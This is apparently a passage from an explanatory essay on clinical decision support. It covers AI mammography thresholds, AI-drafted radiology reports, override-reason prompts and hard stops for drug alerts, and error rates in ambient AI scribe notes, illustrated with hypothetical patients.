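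Readers' willingness to disagree with a first opinion may also depend on whether they think it came from AI or a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader would correct a mistaken first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI as when it came from a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader (81% against 85%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

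Having radiologists read an image before they see the AI's findings does little to help them depart from recommendations for value-based reasons. A radiologist who reads Mrs. Doyle's X-ray without AI forms her own view of what is in the lungs, but does not learn whether Mrs. Doyle would want treatment for it.

### Recall thresholds and small findings

Every breast screening programme must decide how suspicious a mammogram has to be to recall a woman for more tests. The treatment threshold from the chest-pain example applies here, with recall in place of the drug. Let B be the net benefit of recalling a woman who has cancer, and H the harm of recalling a healthy woman, who is alarmed and may have a biopsy. If H is 1 and B is 24, the threshold is a 1/25, or 4%, chance of cancer.

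A woman who has already had two needless biopsies and dreads a third might put H at 3 and B at 22, which gives her a threshold of 12%. If her mammogram suggests a 7% chance of cancer, the programme will recall her even though, by her own priorities, it shouldn't. The radiologist can't correct for this because she reads hundreds of mammograms a week and doesn't know how the women feel about biopsies.

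AI software also applies its own threshold. The product that Taib and colleagues tested showed a mark wherever its suspicion score reached 10 out of 100. They advise vendors to choose thresholds that miss fewer cancers without adding marks, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 with four or more. These aims conflict, because lowering the threshold to catch more cancers also adds marks. A threshold that suits one hospital may also not suit another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system ran at 12 NHS sites, the live images differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting. Resetting it involves a value judgment about how many healthy women to worry for each extra cancer found.

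Women may also disagree about which cancers they want found. In the German study, AI-supported reading found about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and 0.6 of that was ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. Some cases would never cause harm, but doctors can't reliably tell which, so most women have treatment. Some women will be glad of the early warning, while others would rather not have known. A radiologist who dismissed a mark to spare a woman that knowledge would be guessing what she wanted and taking the choice away from her. The screening programme can explain the issue in its invitation, and a woman's doctors can discuss it again if she is recalled.

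Small findings in frail patients raise a similar problem. Suppose Mr. Doyle falls at home and has a chest CT to check for broken ribs. The software outlines a 7 mm nodule in his right lung and suggests another CT in six months. The radiologist agrees the nodule is there, but the request form mentions dementia and frailty, and she doubts a second scan would help him. It would frighten him, and he probably couldn't tolerate surgery if the nodule were cancer. She may well be right, though she has never met him or his wife.

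### Separate controls for the finding and the follow-up

If the viewer has a single pair of buttons, "accept" and "reject", she can't confirm the nodule without also recommending a scan. If she accepts, the recommendation goes into the report, and a hospital that books follow-up automatically will send Mr. Doyle an appointment. If she rejects, the report omits both the scan and the nodule, and the software's record shows an error it didn't make.

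Eight months later, Mr. Doyle coughs up blood. The emergency doctor opens the old report, finds nothing about a nodule, and starts from the beginning. The radiologist had left the nodule out to spare Mr. Doyle a scan, so Dr. Nolan and Mrs. Doyle never had the chance to decide what to do about it.

The screen should have separate questions for whether the finding is present and whether the suggested follow-up suits the patient. The radiologist needs a way to leave the second question to someone who knows the patient.

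| Is the finding present? | Does the follow-up suit this patient? | What goes in the report | How the hospital should count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The nodule, and a CT in six months | Agreement on both |
| Yes | Doubtful; referring doctor to decide | The nodule, and the reason for doubt | Agreement on the finding; follow-up undecided |
| Yes | No; the patient has declined it | The nodule, and his stated wishes | Agreement on the finding; value-based departure on follow-up |
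| No | Not asked | No nodule | Factual disagreement |

Radiologists will probably need the second row most. They seldom speak to the patient, so they can rarely tell a patient's preference from their own assumption about what old people want. A button marked "follow-up not appropriate" would let a radiologist with Dr. Hale's views quietly cancel scans for patients like Mr. Brandt. She should use the third row only if someone has asked the patient, or his proxy, and recorded the answer.

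IHE's option to mark a real finding as relevant only for quality analysis works for trivial findings such as an old scar, which would clutter the report and worry the patient needlessly. It would be a poor way to handle Mr. Doyle's nodule, which matters medically even if he would choose to leave it alone.

Two questions take longer than one, and if only departures need the second answer, departing from a recommendation becomes even slower than accepting it. The software could ask about follow-up only when the radiologist has accepted a finding and the software has suggested a next step. She should then be able to choose any answer with one key. Leaving the decision to the referring doctor also creates work for Dr. Nolan, and the nodule could still be forgotten if the request isn't addressed to her by name. A hospital would have to test whether busy radiologists answer the second question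 thoughtfully or press the same key every time.

### Reports drafted by AI

Software that drafts the whole report makes it harder to separate the finding from the follow-up, because both arrive together as finished prose. The drafts are now good enough that radiologists will often be tempted to sign them unchanged. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found faulty sentences in 11.0% of chest X-ray reports written without AI and 12.3% of those written by the software. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a larger comparison in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. Readers noted missing findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports.

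The drafts can also save time. Radiologists testing *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a model that drafts CT reports for them to copy and edit, reported taking an average of 13 minutes to read a scan and write it up, compared with 26 without it. They also reported that the AI found nothing they had missed, which they attributed to their own careful review beforehand. A department that buys such a tool to read more scans may not leave time for that review. The researchers say that accuracy and safety still need separate evaluation.

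*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, a 2025 study, found that radiologists who used AI drafts in their ordinary work documented faster without a loss of quality. But the study wasn't randomised, and the researchers couldn't make the comparison that matters most here, between an edited draft and a report written independently from the same images. So it can't show whether a draft changes what the radiologist concludes. The mammography experiments give reason to worry that radiologists will miss findings a draft leaves out, since a fluent report that doesn't mention a nodule is at least as reassuring as an image with no mark on it.

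*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) is a design proposal in which software would draft the "impression", the short conclusion that most doctors read first, preferably from findings that the radiologist has confirmed or that the software can link to evidence. The screen would also show the source of each piece of text, such as a measurement, an earlier report or an AI model, and flag unsupported claims.

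A stricter version, in which the software drafts the impression only after the radiologist has confirmed the findings and answered the question about follow-up, would suit value-based departures better. To guard against omissions, she could do a quick first read herself before any AI findings appeared, as the German radiologists did. With the confirmed findings and her answer, the software could then write Mr. Doyle's impression: "7 mm nodule in the right lung. CT in six months if he would want treatment; Dr. Nolan to discuss with his wife."

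## Asking clinicians for a reason when they decline

Software often asks for an explanation when a clinician declines its recommendation. Mrs. Doyle's lung specialist picked a reason from a list and typed a line about her husband. Dr. Nolan had to choose "Other" and fill in a text box before she could leave Mr. Doyle's blood-pressure tablet as it was. Hospitals have long asked doctors for reasons when they override drug warnings, so there is plenty of evidence about what clinicians enter and whether asking helps.

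Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found little written about why hospitals collect reasons, but *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* lists four common purposes. A reason can show later that the doctor knew about a risk, or save the pharmacist a phone call. Having to give one may make the doctor think again. Developers can also use the reasons to fix bad alerts.

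The same answer rarely serves all four. Developers want codes they can count, while pharmacists want to know what the doctor was thinking about a particular patient. *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports that pharmacists often find the reasons ambiguous.

### From no reason to a block

A tool can demand anything from nothing at all to something the clinician can't supply.

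| What the tool demands | What developers can learn from it | What it costs the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | How often clinicians dismiss the recommendation, but not why | One click |
| An optional reason | Why some clinicians dismissed it | Nothing, unless she chooses to answer |
| A required reason | A reason for every override, including made-up ones | Several seconds each time |
| A reason colleagues can read | The same, perhaps with more thought behind it | Time, and some worry about her reputation |
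| A supervisor's permission | A second opinion, but only on departures she thought worth the trouble | A phone call and a wait |
| Nothing will do (a block) | How often it stopped someone, but not whether that person was right | The option itself |

Hospitals call the milder demands *soft stops* and the stricter ones *hard stops*, but they don't agree on what separates the two. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* defines a hard stop as any alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving on, so a doctor could satisfy one by typing a single punctuation mark. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* defines it as an alert that either prevents the order or requires a substantial step first, such as consulting a pharmacist.

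When giving a reason is optional, the data are patchy. Wright and colleagues collected a year of records from 10 US sites, where clinicians overrode 91% of 3.1 million drug interaction alerts. At the eight sites where reasons were optional, the share of overrides with a reason ranged from 8% to 82%. In a primary care study, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians chose "other" for 98 of 496 overrides but explained what they meant in only 18. Clinicians who explain themselves probably have time to spare or a strong opinion, so their reasons may not be typical.

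Requiring a reason ensures that clinicians enter something when they decline, but the entry is often meaningless. Wright and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users typed a space or random characters to get past the screen. The researchers didn't collect typed reasons themselves, partly because they had previously found patients' private details, and sometimes passwords, in such text.

Lists of reasons can also produce unreliable answers. The 10 sites each offered between three and 100 options, 177 in all. Seven sites included options unrelated to drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", and clinicians picked irrelevant options about 85,000 times. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users choose the top item or a random one.

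Even a sensible reason may not reflect what the clinician does next. The most common category of reason was a promise to monitor the patient or take precautions. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) cites a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where the prescriber had said she intended it. At most of the sites Wright and colleagues studied, doctors could not order the monitoring from the alert. They had to close it, find another screen and remember to place the order there.

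Hussain and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of drug safety alerts and found no sign that prescribers accepted more advice when they had to justify refusing it. The only change that appeared to help was matching alerts to people's roles, for example by sending some alerts to pharmacists. The alert systems also differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of requiring a reason. Still, the review gives hospitals little basis for assuming that the requirement improves decisions.

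Wright and colleagues sorted all 177 reasons into 12 categories, none of which was about what the patient wanted. Suppose a man with severe pain understands that two of his drugs interact and would rather take the risk than give one up. His doctor would probably pick "benefit outweighs risk", one of the three most used categories. Clinicians chose reasons in that category more than 365,000 times, but nobody can tell how often the patient had made that judgment.

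Asking a supervisor for permission involves a second person, so it has the drawbacks that Pozzi and colleagues saw in requiring a second doctor's opinion. A junior doctor may also decide that the conversation isn't worth having.

### Reasons that colleagues can read

An *accountable justification* alert asks the clinician for a written reason and shows it to other clinicians. Suppose Dr. Nolan orders an opioid for a patient who meets the alert's criteria. A message warns her about the risks and suggests alternatives, such as physiotherapy. If she goes ahead, a second message asks her to type a justification, which goes into the report of the visit. If she leaves the box empty, the report will include the sentence "No justification was given for prescribing an opioid."

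*A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* explains the thinking behind this design. The box is meant to slow the clinician down slightly and prompt her to reconsider. It is also meant to make an order that goes against the guideline "feel non-normative", and to make her care what her peers will think of a poor excuse.

Researchers first had success with these alerts in antibiotic prescribing, where they reduced inappropriate prescriptions for acute respiratory infections. The method suits that problem well because antibiotics don't cure colds, and a doctor shouldn't prescribe a useless drug just because a patient wants it. Such prescriptions should be rare, so it is fair for an alert to make them feel unusual.

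The same can't be said of Mrs. Doyle's decision. Some patients with her cancer will want surgery and some won't, and her specialist did nothing abnormal by listening to her. An alert that made declining surgery feel deviant would discourage the specialist from respecting an ordinary choice. Mwadime objected to preselected boxes because they make disagreement look like an exception, which is what accountable justification is designed to do.

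In 2019, three pilot studies at primary care clinics in Chicago tested the method on problems that fall in between. Each study covered one problem: opioids, risky drug combinations in older adults, or unnecessary tests in older adults, such as prostate cancer blood tests for men aged 76 and over. In total, 50 clinicians typed 560 justifications.

Clinicians gave a justification for 76% of the opioid alerts, 42% of the drug-combination alerts and 21% of the testing alerts. When they went ahead with an order without giving one, they allowed the omission to be recorded. Either they weren't much worried about their colleagues' opinion, or they doubted that any colleague would read the record.

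When clinicians did type something, it averaged 28.7 characters, about the length of the entry "has tried 4 other therapies". Many just named a diagnosis or symptom, such as "anxiety". Others gave some context, such as that the patient had taken the drug for years. A third group mentioned a conversation with the patient. One of these entries was just the word "discussed", but some were detailed, including one from a doctor who discussed the risks at every visit with a patient "very reluctant" to stop the medication.

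Three physicians then rated how clinically appropriate each justification was. They had to talk through 391 of the 560 before settling on a score, and they rated 65% as uncertain. This means that a colleague who reads only the justification usually can't tell a good decision from a bad one. It doesn't mean that 65% of the decisions were doubtful, because the raters didn't see the rest of the record.

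### What a short reason can show

Value-based reasons are even harder to judge from a line of text. Dr. Hale's "Patient prefers monitoring" is 26 characters long, close to the Chicago average, but it is misleading because he never asked Mr. Brandt what he wanted. Mrs. Doyle's specialist could have written "Must be able to lift husband" in 28 characters. A colleague would learn much more from that, because it states something the patient cares about and suggests how surgery would interfere with it.

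The main problem with these entries is that even a good one can't show that Mrs. Doyle knew surgery was her best chance of a cure, or that waiting three months was medically defensible. Their shortness matters less, since one specific detail fits easily. A reader would have to check the consultation note to find out what she knew, and the scans and biopsy to judge whether the delay was defensible. A typed reason can refer the reader to those records.

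The Chicago alerts also dealt mostly with patients who wanted something risky, such as another opioid prescription. The researchers suggest that an alert might help a doctor talk such a patient out of it. That could be useful when the patient hasn't understood the danger. If he has understood it and still wants the drug, the doctor has to decide whether prescribing it is acceptable medicine, and writing a longer justification won't settle that question.

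### How often reviewers side with the clinician

Hospitals usually make overriding alerts harder because they believe clinicians do it too often. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. These ranges are too wide to support any general claim about whether clinicians ignore good advice or rightly ignore bad advice.

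The type of alert explains some of the spread. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) studied three years of alerts at a large teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of them, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. Of every 100 alerts, clinicians rightly overrode about 44, wrongly overrode about 29 and accepted the other 27.

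| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Patient allergy | 96.5% |
| Switch to a drug on the hospital's list | 82.5% |
| Switch because of the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Switch because of poor kidney function | 2.2% |

A hospital that required a reason for every override would interrupt doctors as often over duplicate drug alerts, which they were nearly always right to override, as over kidney function alerts, which they were nearly always wrong to override.

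Many alerts aren't worth showing. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers found only 28 of 382 alerts clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure makes the system look worse than it was. Still, clinicians who see many useless alerts get used to dismissing all of them, which is known as *alert fatigue*. Ray and Wilson (2026) caution that the criteria for identifying it are poorly defined.

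These studies cover drug-safety alerts, which may be relevant far less often than modern AI recommendations. Their reviewers also judged overrides on clinical grounds. An 80-year-old might take a sleeping pill knowing that it raises her risk of falling, because she would rather take that chance than lie awake every night. If her doctor overrides an alert suggesting a safer drug and doesn't record why, a reviewer working from the guideline will probably mark the override inappropriate. Some of the 74% of age-based overrides that failed review may have been like this, but we can't tell how many from the published figures.

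### A standard list that includes the patient

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has sponsored an attempt to fix the lists of override reasons. *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2024) started with 30 articles and 150 reasons from six organisations, including three health systems. ("PC CDS" stands for patient-centred clinical decision support.) Boxwala and colleagues then added patients' reasons for declining advice, since existing software offered few of them.

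The result groups reasons for declining a recommendation into six domains, divided into 28 subdomains. The recommendation might not apply to the patient, come at a bad time, rest on weak evidence, lead to a bad outcome, conflict with the patient's preferences or values, or be impractical. The domain for patient preferences and values has four subdomains. A follow-up report, *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025), suggests short wording for the screen.

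| Subdomain for preferences and values | Example of wording on the screen |
|---|---|
| Patient fears discomfort | "Patient concerned about ___", such as pain or side effects |
| Patient doesn't want to change, or thinks the change unnecessary | "Patient prefers current plan" |
| Patient has a cultural or religious reason | "Patient's beliefs" |
| Patient prefers an alternative | "Patient prefers ___", such as medication |

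This list is much better than one with no entry for preferences. Boxwala and colleagues also treat "Patient refuses/declines" with no further context as a category to avoid. They include it because current software often records refusals that way, but they keep it outside the main list and hope that tools will replace it with something more specific. HL7's example, "Patient refused", falls into this category.

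Mrs. Doyle's reasons still don't fit into one category. She is afraid of being short of breath, which belongs in the first row. She would rather have a scan, which belongs in the last. She also has nobody to look after her husband, which falls under the sixth domain as inadequate caregiver or social support. That last reason is worth recording separately because she might object less to surgery if the hospital could arrange care for Mr. Doyle.

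None of the suggested wording mentions goals. The four subdomains describe what a patient fears, believes or would rather have, but Mrs. Doyle's main reason is something she is trying to do. Her specialist could choose "Patient prefers ___" with the scan in the blank, but the record would then show what she chose and leave out why. Developers, rather than clinicians, are supposed to fill in the blanks before the software goes live, so the specialist would have this option only if somebody had thought of the scan in advance.

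"Risks outweigh benefits" can also be misread. It belongs to the domain about health outcomes, which Boxwala and colleagues associate mainly with clinicians' own reasons. But a patient who gives up a chance of cure to avoid breathlessness is also weighing risks against benefits. If her doctor chooses that option, an analyst may mistake the departure for a medical disagreement.

### How the reason travels

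Clinicians' reasons have to reach the people who maintain the software. HL7's *CDS Hooks*, the format for cards like Mrs. Doyle's, can carry each reason as a code with display text.

HL7 doesn't specify which reasons to offer, but the AHRQ list could supply them. Boxwala and colleagues illustrate this with a sample card about stroke risk, which offers the reasons "Contraindication: GI bleeding", "Medication is expensive" and "Other". The first reason maps to a general code for any contraindication, so hospitals could compare their figures even if they worded the reasons differently.

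CDS Hooks records a clinician's reason for declining as a Coding, a data type that holds a single code. Some experts would prefer the more flexible CodeableConcept, which pairs one or more standard codes with a plain-language description. HL7's *CDSHooks Feedback*, part of the working draft of version 3.0, still uses Coding, but it allows a reason to consist of a code, a comment or both, so clinicians could explain their reasons in their own words if no code fits.

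Boxwala and colleagues point out that even with the change of data type, analysts would receive only the general code, not the specific wording shown on the clinician's screen. A developer might learn that 40 patients preferred an alternative without learning that all 40 wanted a later scan. Clinicians could add that detail in the comment field, but someone would have to read the comments.

Boxwala and colleagues recommend first registering the AHRQ codes with HL7, then testing them in hospitals, and then proposing them for SNOMED CT, a widely used dictionary of clinical terms. As of their 2025 report, nobody had piloted the subdomains in practice, and only four people had given detailed interviews about the on-screen wording.

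### One tap for the patient's goals

A button on the card reading "Doesn't fit this patient's goals", next to "Accept" and "Modify", would be simpler and would cover most value-based departures. One tap would record the reason, close the card and let the clinician continue. An optional one-line text field would ask, "What matters to the patient?"

Mrs. Doyle's specialist would tap the button and type "Must be able to lift husband". The software should copy that line into the note so that the specialist doesn't have to write it twice. It should also let the specialist order the later scan from the same screen, since the plan includes that scan as well as declining surgery.

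The card needs two other quick exits, "I think the facts are wrong" and "Dismiss". Without a plain dismissal, clinicians in a hurry would use the goals button as the fastest way out, even for patients whose goals nobody had asked about, and its count would be too high. Wright and colleagues' suspicion about top items points to the same problem.

Developers would learn something different from each of the three answers. Suppose 30 of every 100 specialists who see the surgery card for patients over 75 tap the goals button. The prediction may be accurate, but the card probably needs another option, such as a later scan. If the same number report that the facts are wrong, someone should check the model or the data it uses.

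Patients may read the reason a clinician records for declining a recommendation, so Boxwala and colleagues advise developers to choose respectful, non-judgemental phrases. "Patient refused" makes the patient sound difficult, so a better option is "Doesn't fit this patient's goals", which attributes the mismatch to the recommendation.

A tap shouldn't dismiss the recommendation permanently. Mrs. Doyle agreed to reconsider surgery in three months, so the card should return when the new scan is ready, or earlier if her condition changes. It should stay hidden until then, because if it reappeared every time someone opened her record, each doctor she saw would have to decline surgery on her behalf again.

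The button wouldn't catch Dr. Hale any better than a longer list of reasons with compulsory text would. With either one, the hospital would still have to ask his patients. For doctors who have had the conversation with their patients, one tap would remove most of the extra time that declining takes. If declining took Dr. Pike 3 seconds instead of 25, his 30 departures would take him a minute and a half instead of twelve and a half minutes.

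No published study seems to have tested a button like this. A hospital could try it on one card and compare the answers with what patients report. It should also follow another recommendation from Boxwala and colleagues, to ask for a reason only if someone will use it. Several of the experts they interviewed suspected that clinicians answer more carefully when they expect someone to act on the answer, and otherwise pick the first option.

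### When friction prevents harm

Some warnings should take more than one tap to dismiss. A tired doctor who types an extra zero can kill a patient, so a dose warning should take longer to dismiss than a suggested vitamin D test. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* cites a 22% decrease in prescription errors associated with drug alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that only alerts that interrupt the prescriber have support from randomised trials. Passive alerts also looked effective, but only in weaker studies.

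The best-known trial of a hard stop shows both how well one can work and what can go wrong. It involved warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. Researchers in Philadelphia randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to usual practice or to a "nearly hard stop" when they ordered one drug for a patient taking the other. Penn Medicine reports that 57.2% of the hard-stop alerts led to the desired response, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

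The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had gone without a drug they needed. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm.

The group had received 194 hard-stop alerts, and 111 ended with the desired response, which was that the clinician didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes. At the control group's rate, about 26 would have done so. So the hard stop deterred roughly 85 extra orders, or about 21 for each delayed treatment. That ratio doesn't establish that the hard stop did more good than harm, because the trial doesn't show how many of the 85 orders would have caused a bleed. The desired response could also include cases where a patient needed the antibiotic and didn't get it.

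A review of hard stops, summarised by TechTarget, concluded that they have an important role but need careful design, testing with users and checks for harm. In one study it covered, clinicians readily accepted the hard stops, probably because they rarely encountered one.

### A rule for adding friction

The treatment threshold from the chest-pain example can be adapted to this problem. Friction does good when it stops a mistake, and does harm when it stops or delays a good decision. Let q be the share of departures that are mistakes, s the share of those mistakes that the friction would stop, and M the harm each one would do. Let r be the share of good departures that it would stop or delay, D the harm of each of those, and c the cost in clinicians' time per departure. Friction is worth adding when

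q × s × M > (1 − q) × r × D + c

Suppose a doctor enters ten times the usual dose of a blood thinner and wants to dismiss the warning. Assume that 95% of such orders are slips, that a hard stop would catch 80% of the slips, and that each slip would do 50 units of harm. The left side, the harm prevented, is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 50 = 38. If the hard stop also delays a fifth of the correct orders, at 50 units of harm each, that adds 0.05 × 0.2 × 50 = 0.5 to the right side. Adding 0.1 for the doctor's time brings the right side to only 0.6, so the hard stop is easily worth it.

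For the surgery card, suppose that only 10% of specialists who decline it are making a mistake, and that requiring a reason would prevent a tenth of those mistakes, again at 50 units each. The left side is 0.1 × 0.1 × 50 = 0.5. If the requirement also led a tenth of the other patients to have surgery they didn't want, at 20 units each, the right side would be 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8 before counting anyone's time, so requiring a reason would do more harm than good.

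These numbers are invented, but hospitals can estimate some of the real ones. The study by Nanji and colleagues gives a rough value of q for each type of alert, about 98% for kidney function and 2% for duplicate drugs. For age-based alerts, a hospital would first have to find out how many of the apparent mistakes were patients' informed choices.

The formula can justify intervening even when clinicians depart from a recommendation for a patient's sake. If half the specialists who declined surgery were like Dr. Hale, q would be 50%, and the case for intervening would be strong. But a text box would stop hardly any of those mistakes, because these doctors believe their own reasons. With s near zero, the left side stays near zero however serious the mistakes are. A preselected appointment with a surgeon would be much more likely to catch the error.

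Any extra steps the software requires should also depend on how dangerous the order is, not on whether the clinician agrees with the software. Accepting a recommendation can be as risky as declining one. If Dr. Nolan's software proposes doubling Mr. Doyle's dose of a drug that could make him faint, she should have to confirm the order before it goes through.

Where friction is justified, it should help the doctor notice the mistake. Wright and colleagues suggest that an alert about warfarin show the patient's latest clotting test, and that an alert about heart rhythm let the doctor order an ECG immediately. Both are more useful than a box for explaining why she disagrees. The Philadelphia trial also suggests a need for an emergency route, so that the patient gets an urgent drug at once and the pharmacist phones the doctor afterwards.

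## Ambient documentation: drafts, edits and signing

Signing a drafted note takes almost no effort, which is much of its appeal. This works well when a visit ends with the usual treatment. But if the patient declined it, the draft may leave out the reason, as Mrs. Doyle's did, or describe a plan nobody agreed to.

### From recording to signature

Suppose Dr. Nolan sees Mr. Reyes, a 61-year-old roofer with high cholesterol. His chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years is about 12%, and a statin would lower it to about 9%. Dr. Nolan's record system recommends one. Mr. Reyes took a statin a few years ago, and his thighs ached until he stopped. Dr. Nolan explains that the drug may not have caused the aches and that they may not come back. He believes her, but he doesn't want to risk aching legs while he still works on ladders. He retires in April and will reconsider then. She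 dismisses the recommendation.

An ambient tool has recorded the conversation. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* says such tools can then transcribe it, summarise the transcript (often with a template), suggest clinical codes, and draft letters or propose actions such as referrals. Any of these steps can omit Mr. Reyes's reason.

| Stage | What the tool or doctor does | How Mr. Reyes's reason can get lost |
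|---|---|---|
| Recording | The tool captures the conversation | He explained about the ladders at an earlier visit, or only pointed to his thighs |
| Transcript | The tool turns speech into text and labels the speakers | It attributes his words to someone else in the room |
| Draft | The tool summarises the transcript in sections | The summary mentions the statin but not the roofs |
| Codes and orders | The tool suggests diagnoses, billing codes or prescriptions | A code for a side effect takes the place of his decision |
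| Edit | The doctor corrects and shortens the draft | She cuts his explanation because it sounds like chat |
| Signature | The doctor approves the note | Whatever remains becomes her account of his decision |

Better summarising would prevent only some of these losses. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) distinguishes content that the model dropped from content that was never in the recording. To recover the second kind, the tool needs access to earlier notes, or the doctor has to say aloud what the patient has shown her. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, some of whom already describe aloud what they are shown, for example by naming the arm when a patient points to a rash.

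### A draft that gets the statin wrong

A few seconds after Mr. Reyes leaves, this draft appears:

> High cholesterol. Risks discussed. Patient non-compliant with statin treatment. Start atorvastatin 20 mg daily per guideline. Recheck cholesterol in three months.

His reason is missing. "Non-compliant" describes someone who agreed to a treatment and didn't follow it, whereas Mr. Reyes turned down an offer. The plan is what a guideline might advise for a man with his risk, and it isn't what he and Dr. Nolan decided. She changes the note to:

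> He has high cholesterol. His ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke is 12%, or about 9% with a statin. We discussed both figures. He declines a statin for now because his thighs ached on one before and he works on roofs. He knows the aches may not return. I did not start a statin. We will reconsider this when he retires in April.

Apart from the first two words, she has typed all of this herself, 51 words in total. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* assumes an average typing speed of 52 words a minute, and at that speed her typing takes about a minute. She also has to delete the wrong sentences and cancel the prescription if the software has prepared one.

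When she typed every note herself, "started atorvastatin" and "declines atorvastatin" took about equally long. The accurate note still takes her about as long, because she types much the same words, but the tool has made the inaccurate one nearly instant. The difference is now about a minute, much like the one in her medication queue.

A shorter correction would close most of that gap. "Declines statin for now: past leg pain, works on roofs. Reconsider April" is 12 words and takes about 14 seconds. It keeps his reason but leaves "Risks discussed" as the only sign that he knew what he was giving up. That may be the best she can do on a busy afternoon.

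If Dr. Nolan had signed the original draft and Mr. Reyes had a heart attack two years later, his cardiologist and a colleague reviewing her care would both conclude that she prescribed a statin and he failed to take it. Her record system's log would show that she dismissed the statin recommendation that same day, which contradicts her note. The recording could settle the matter if anyone had kept it. NHS England suggests that buyers ask how long the audio and transcripts are kept, because after that the signed note may be the only evidence of what the patient wanted. A reader of the corrected version can see that Mr. Reyes knew the figures, that his reason was relevant to the choice, and that his doctor planned to raise it again.

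### How often drafts are wrong

Few drafts would contain all three of these errors, but real drafts contain errors like each of them.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians checked 356 AI drafts of their own notes. The physicians found that 18% of the drafts left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained something invented, and 9.3% misused something a speaker had said. About 5% had an error that could have done serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

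The physicians also rated each error's potential to cause harm from 0 to 5. They gave a 1 to a draft that left out the patient's supplements and a discussion of risks and benefits. That rating is reasonable as a measure of danger to the patient, but a record of the discussion shows that a patient like Mr. Reyes made an informed choice. A hospital that follows up only the most dangerous errors would never review the omission of that record.

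In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products, producing 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. A physician on the research team checked a sample of the surviving findings and upheld 20 of 21, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12 others. But the rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. In the notes used to test this, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%.

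Several of these errors would distort a decision like Mr. Reyes's. One draft turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions, and others recorded advice that the clinician hadn't given. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed to a wrist brace, but two of the products recorded the splint as applied. A tool could make the same mistake with a patient who agrees to a statin and then changes his mind. Some of the Irvine clinicians had seen drafts keep a patient's earlier account unless someone restated the later one.

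Fox and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which 50 doctors checked nearly 13,000 sentences. The doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and omissions affecting 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. At that omission rate, about seven sentences would be lost from a conversation of 200.

Doctors' notes aren't a perfect standard either. In a comparison by one vendor, which Fox and colleagues also describe, reviewers found invented details in 31% of AI notes and 20% of notes that physicians wrote for the same visits. *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes*, a news report, describes a US Veterans Health Administration study in which 18 clinicians wrote consistently better notes than 11 AI tools from recordings of standardised visits.

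None of these studies measured how often a draft leaves out a patient's reason for declining treatment. Fox and colleagues sorted most of their findings into 17 groups, from missing allergies to invented dates, and none of the groups is about what patients wanted. The closest evidence is from the Irvine interviews, where some specialists said drafts often reduced their counselling to a vague mention of "risks".

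### What clinicians change

The Davis physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft, but averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Of the 960 notes with editing data, 14.9% were left unchanged. Leaving a draft unchanged doesn't necessarily mean the physician was careless. Physicians had no safety concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so many of the unchanged notes may have needed no edits. A hospital can't use the editing rate to distinguish those notes from the ones that should have been edited.

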